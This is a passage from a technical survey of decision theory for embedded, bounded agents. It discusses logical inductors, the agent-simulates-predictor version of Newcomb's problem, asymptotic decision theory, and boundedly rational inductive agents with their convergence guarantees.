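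An agent that uses these beliefs to take the action with the highest expected value at the market's prices can keep avoiding an action because of a wrong estimate of its value. If the prices give the action zero probability, bets about what would happen if the agent took it never pay out, so traders can't correct the estimate, and the agent never tries the action. The proof-searching agent left the $10 bill for a similar reason. Random exploration would expose the error, but Oesterheld and colleagues, like Garrabrant, think that a theory of rational choice shouldn't require randomness.

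### Agent simulates predictor

Exploration also fails in *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can reason about the agent's program but can't run it. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out whether the opaque box holds the million.

Suppose the agent does this and then takes whatever pays more. Taking both boxes pays an extra $1,000 whatever the agent has found out, so it takes both. The predictor can deduce this choice from the agent's program, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent would have taken only the opaque box without this knowledge, it would have gotten $1 million on a slower computer, because the predictor could have foreseen that choice instead.

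Learning from experience leads some agents to do worse in Newcomb's problem. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* considers an agent that uses a logical inductor and occasionally explores at times the weak predictor can't foresee. When the agent usually takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, so exploring by taking only that box earns $0 instead of $1,000. When it usually takes one box, the opaque box is full, so exploring by taking both earns $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Two-boxing always looks $1,000 better, so the agent learns to two-box and ends up with $1,000 a round. The learners that Bell and colleagues studied settled on two-boxing for the same reason.

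The agent could avoid this by choosing a policy before it runs the predictor, much as UDT chooses a policy before it makes observations. But here it would have to disregard something it has worked out rather than observed. Benson-Tilsen thinks an agent should take one box in this problem, but he finds it unclear how a procedure could be updateless about logical facts. An earlier stage of the agent would have to choose the policy, and it is worse at judging policies because it has done less thinking. It isn't clear when a later stage should stick to the earlier stage's choice.

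The problem isn't formally fair, because if two agents both take one box and the weak predictor can understand only one of their programs, only that agent will find the million. People disagree about whether this is a reason to set the problem aside. Some suspect that a theory can do well on it only by doing badly on other problems. Others see no sign of such a trade-off, and little point in defining fairness to exclude the problem. They argue that if one theory did well on problems like this and another did well on the rest, a third could identify the kind of problem and use the appropriate theory. They would judge theories by how they trade off performance across the problems that people and AI systems will actually face. Their opponents answer that studying fair problems is separate from designing practical algorithms and has already been productive, since one class of fair problems led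 to CDT and another to timeless decision theory.

The argument for a combined theory is hasty, because success on one problem sometimes rules out success on another. For example, no theory in Fallenstein's framework can win both of LaVictoire and Herreshoff's problems, even though it has the source code of the one it faces. But nobody in this dispute showed that winning the agent-simulates-predictor problem requires losing another. Judging theories by the problems agents will meet also requires an estimate of how common weak predictors are.

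### Asymptotic decision theory

Standard theories treat the environment as a function that takes the agent's action and returns a result. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that this doesn't work for an agent that is part of the environment. Garrabrant's *asymptotic decision theory* (ADT) again models the environment as a function, but one that takes the whole agent as input.

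The agent has a finite list of such models and a finite list of simple strategies, such as "always take one box". It faces a series of decisions and finds out its payoff soon after each one. In every round it proceeds as follows:

1. It puts its own program in the slot of each model and uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff. It rejects any model whose estimate doesn't match the payoff it expects in reality.
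2. For each remaining model, it estimates the payoff of an agent that copies whichever listed strategy does best there.
3. It picks the model with the highest estimate and acts as that agent would.

If the chosen model was too optimistic, the real payoff falls short of the estimate and the model is likely to fail the check in later rounds.

This method handles the agent-simulates-predictor problem without exploration. In the true model, the predictor reasons about whatever is in the slot, so "always take one box" earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000. An agent that learns to use this model will take one box. ADT also appears to do well in Parfit's desert problem, but it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

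It optimizes each choice separately, so it can't plan a sequence of actions. It also needs a finite list of models, because the agent always picks the most optimistic model that it hasn't rejected. For example, a button might always give an electric shock, while the agent has an infinite list of models. In the *n*th model, the button gives *n* shocks and then a reward of 1 for every later press. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still a model in which the next press brings a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

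ADT does badly on evil problems even with a finite list. In the version with a plain box and a shiny box, Omega predicts which box the ADT agent will choose and always puts the $1,000 in the other one. The agent switches between the boxes and averages about $5. Against the same predictions, the strategies "always plain" and "always shiny" would each have averaged about $500.

The original paper on ADT contained a theorem that copying the best strategy does at least as well as every strategy on the list. The theorem is false, even for problems that are not evil. Suppose an agent gets a reward for making the same move as an opponent, who chooses independently but with the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing left or always playing right would earn the reward every time. But the original method mixes equally good strategies in equal proportions, so the two players match only half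 the time. The 2018 writeup conjectures that ADT is optimal if every model on its list is "regret-free", but attempts to prove or disprove this had failed by then.

### Agents that hold hypotheses to their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues give a reward only to the option the agent chooses, which avoids the question of what an untaken action would have paid. To show why, they describe an offer in which option *a*₀ pays 1/2, and option *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew all logical facts would know which option it was going to choose and would therefore prefer the other one, so no such agent can follow standard theory here.

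Their *boundedly rational inductive agent* faces a sequence of decisions. In round *t* it chooses an option, estimates its reward as *eₜ* and receives *rₜ*, both between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within a given time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward *hₜ*. The agent must meet two conditions:

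- *No overestimation.* In the limit, the average of *eₜ* − *rₜ* is at most 0.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The sum of *rₜ* − *hₜ* over the tests so far must go to minus infinity across the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

In the offer above, consider the hypothesis "take *a*₀ and expect 1/2". Taking *a*₀ always yields the predicted 1/2, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 1/2 or more. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn at least 1/2 on average. Since *a*₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take *a*₀ in a share of rounds that approaches 100%. The agent similarly learns to treat unpredictable digits of π as fair coin tosses.

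Such agents can be built by running an auction among hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(*ti*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *t*. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which prevents lasting overestimation. But each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again.

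The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. The same amount isn't enough if the agent keeps facing real choices in which its estimates are below 1. If it were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, which violates coverage.

In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the hypothesis "take one box and expect the million" is accurate, so the agent learns to take one box. This depends on the predictor foreseeing the agent's tests of the hypothesis. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, an agent that normally takes both boxes could test one-boxing at moments the predictor can't foresee. It would find the opaque box empty each time and could reject the hypothesis without violating either condition.

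Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard of rationality because of another version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability *p*, option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more than that. Always choosing option 1 earns 0.75 per round, and always choosing option 2 earns 0.25. Yet always choosing option 1 has a regret of 0.25 per round, because option 2 would have paid 1 with *p* unchanged. Always choosing option 2 has no regret, so minimizing regret here minimizes reward. This result depends on comparing options within a round, as work on bandit problems usually does. If we compare whole policies instead, always choosing option 1 has no regret.

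When two of these agents play a game against each other, each earns in the limit at least its *maximin* value, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin values, some pair of these agents will converge to a pattern as close to it as we like. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the maximin value is 1, so two agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time and earn nearly 2 each, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round.

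In the proof, each agent occasionally tests the hypothesis "defect and expect more", but the agents coordinate so that both defect in those rounds. Defection then earns only 1, which counts against the hypothesis. The criterion allows this because it doesn't require tests to be representative of other rounds. It also allows outcomes barely better than mutual defection, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

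### Limit guarantees and single decisions

Clifton and DiGiovanni give logical induction as an example of a standard that offers little guidance. They summarize convergence results as showing, roughly, that if you try various strategies and keep using the ones that have done best, your performance will approach the best possible, given unlimited data. But they care about decisions such as how to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, where people observe only proxies for the outcome that matters and need further assumptions to draw conclusions from them. Such decisions may also involve traps. The objection is stronger because a logical inductor is unconstrained for its first trillion days, and every decision a person will ever make falls within that time.

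The best reply is that no theory can give the general guidance they want. Oesterheld and colleagues say no theory could specify the best use of ten hours of computing time for any given problem, or the right odds for a bet with a colleague on an unproved conjecture. A theory can still require that a reasoner not go on forever making errors that an efficient procedure could exploit. This is a substantial demand, since ten of the older requirements for good reasoning follow from it. Researchers can also prove guarantees for limited time if they assume more about the problem. For example, Russell and Subramanian assume a known distribution of arrival times for their mail sorter, and Kosoy and Pathak assume a known class of hypotheses for their polynomial-time learner.

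The reply shows that non-exploitability is a meaningful standard, but even on this account it isn't sufficient on its own. Someone who has to make a single bet on a conjecture tonight can offer any odds without violating the criterion for either logical inductors or boundedly rational inductive agents.
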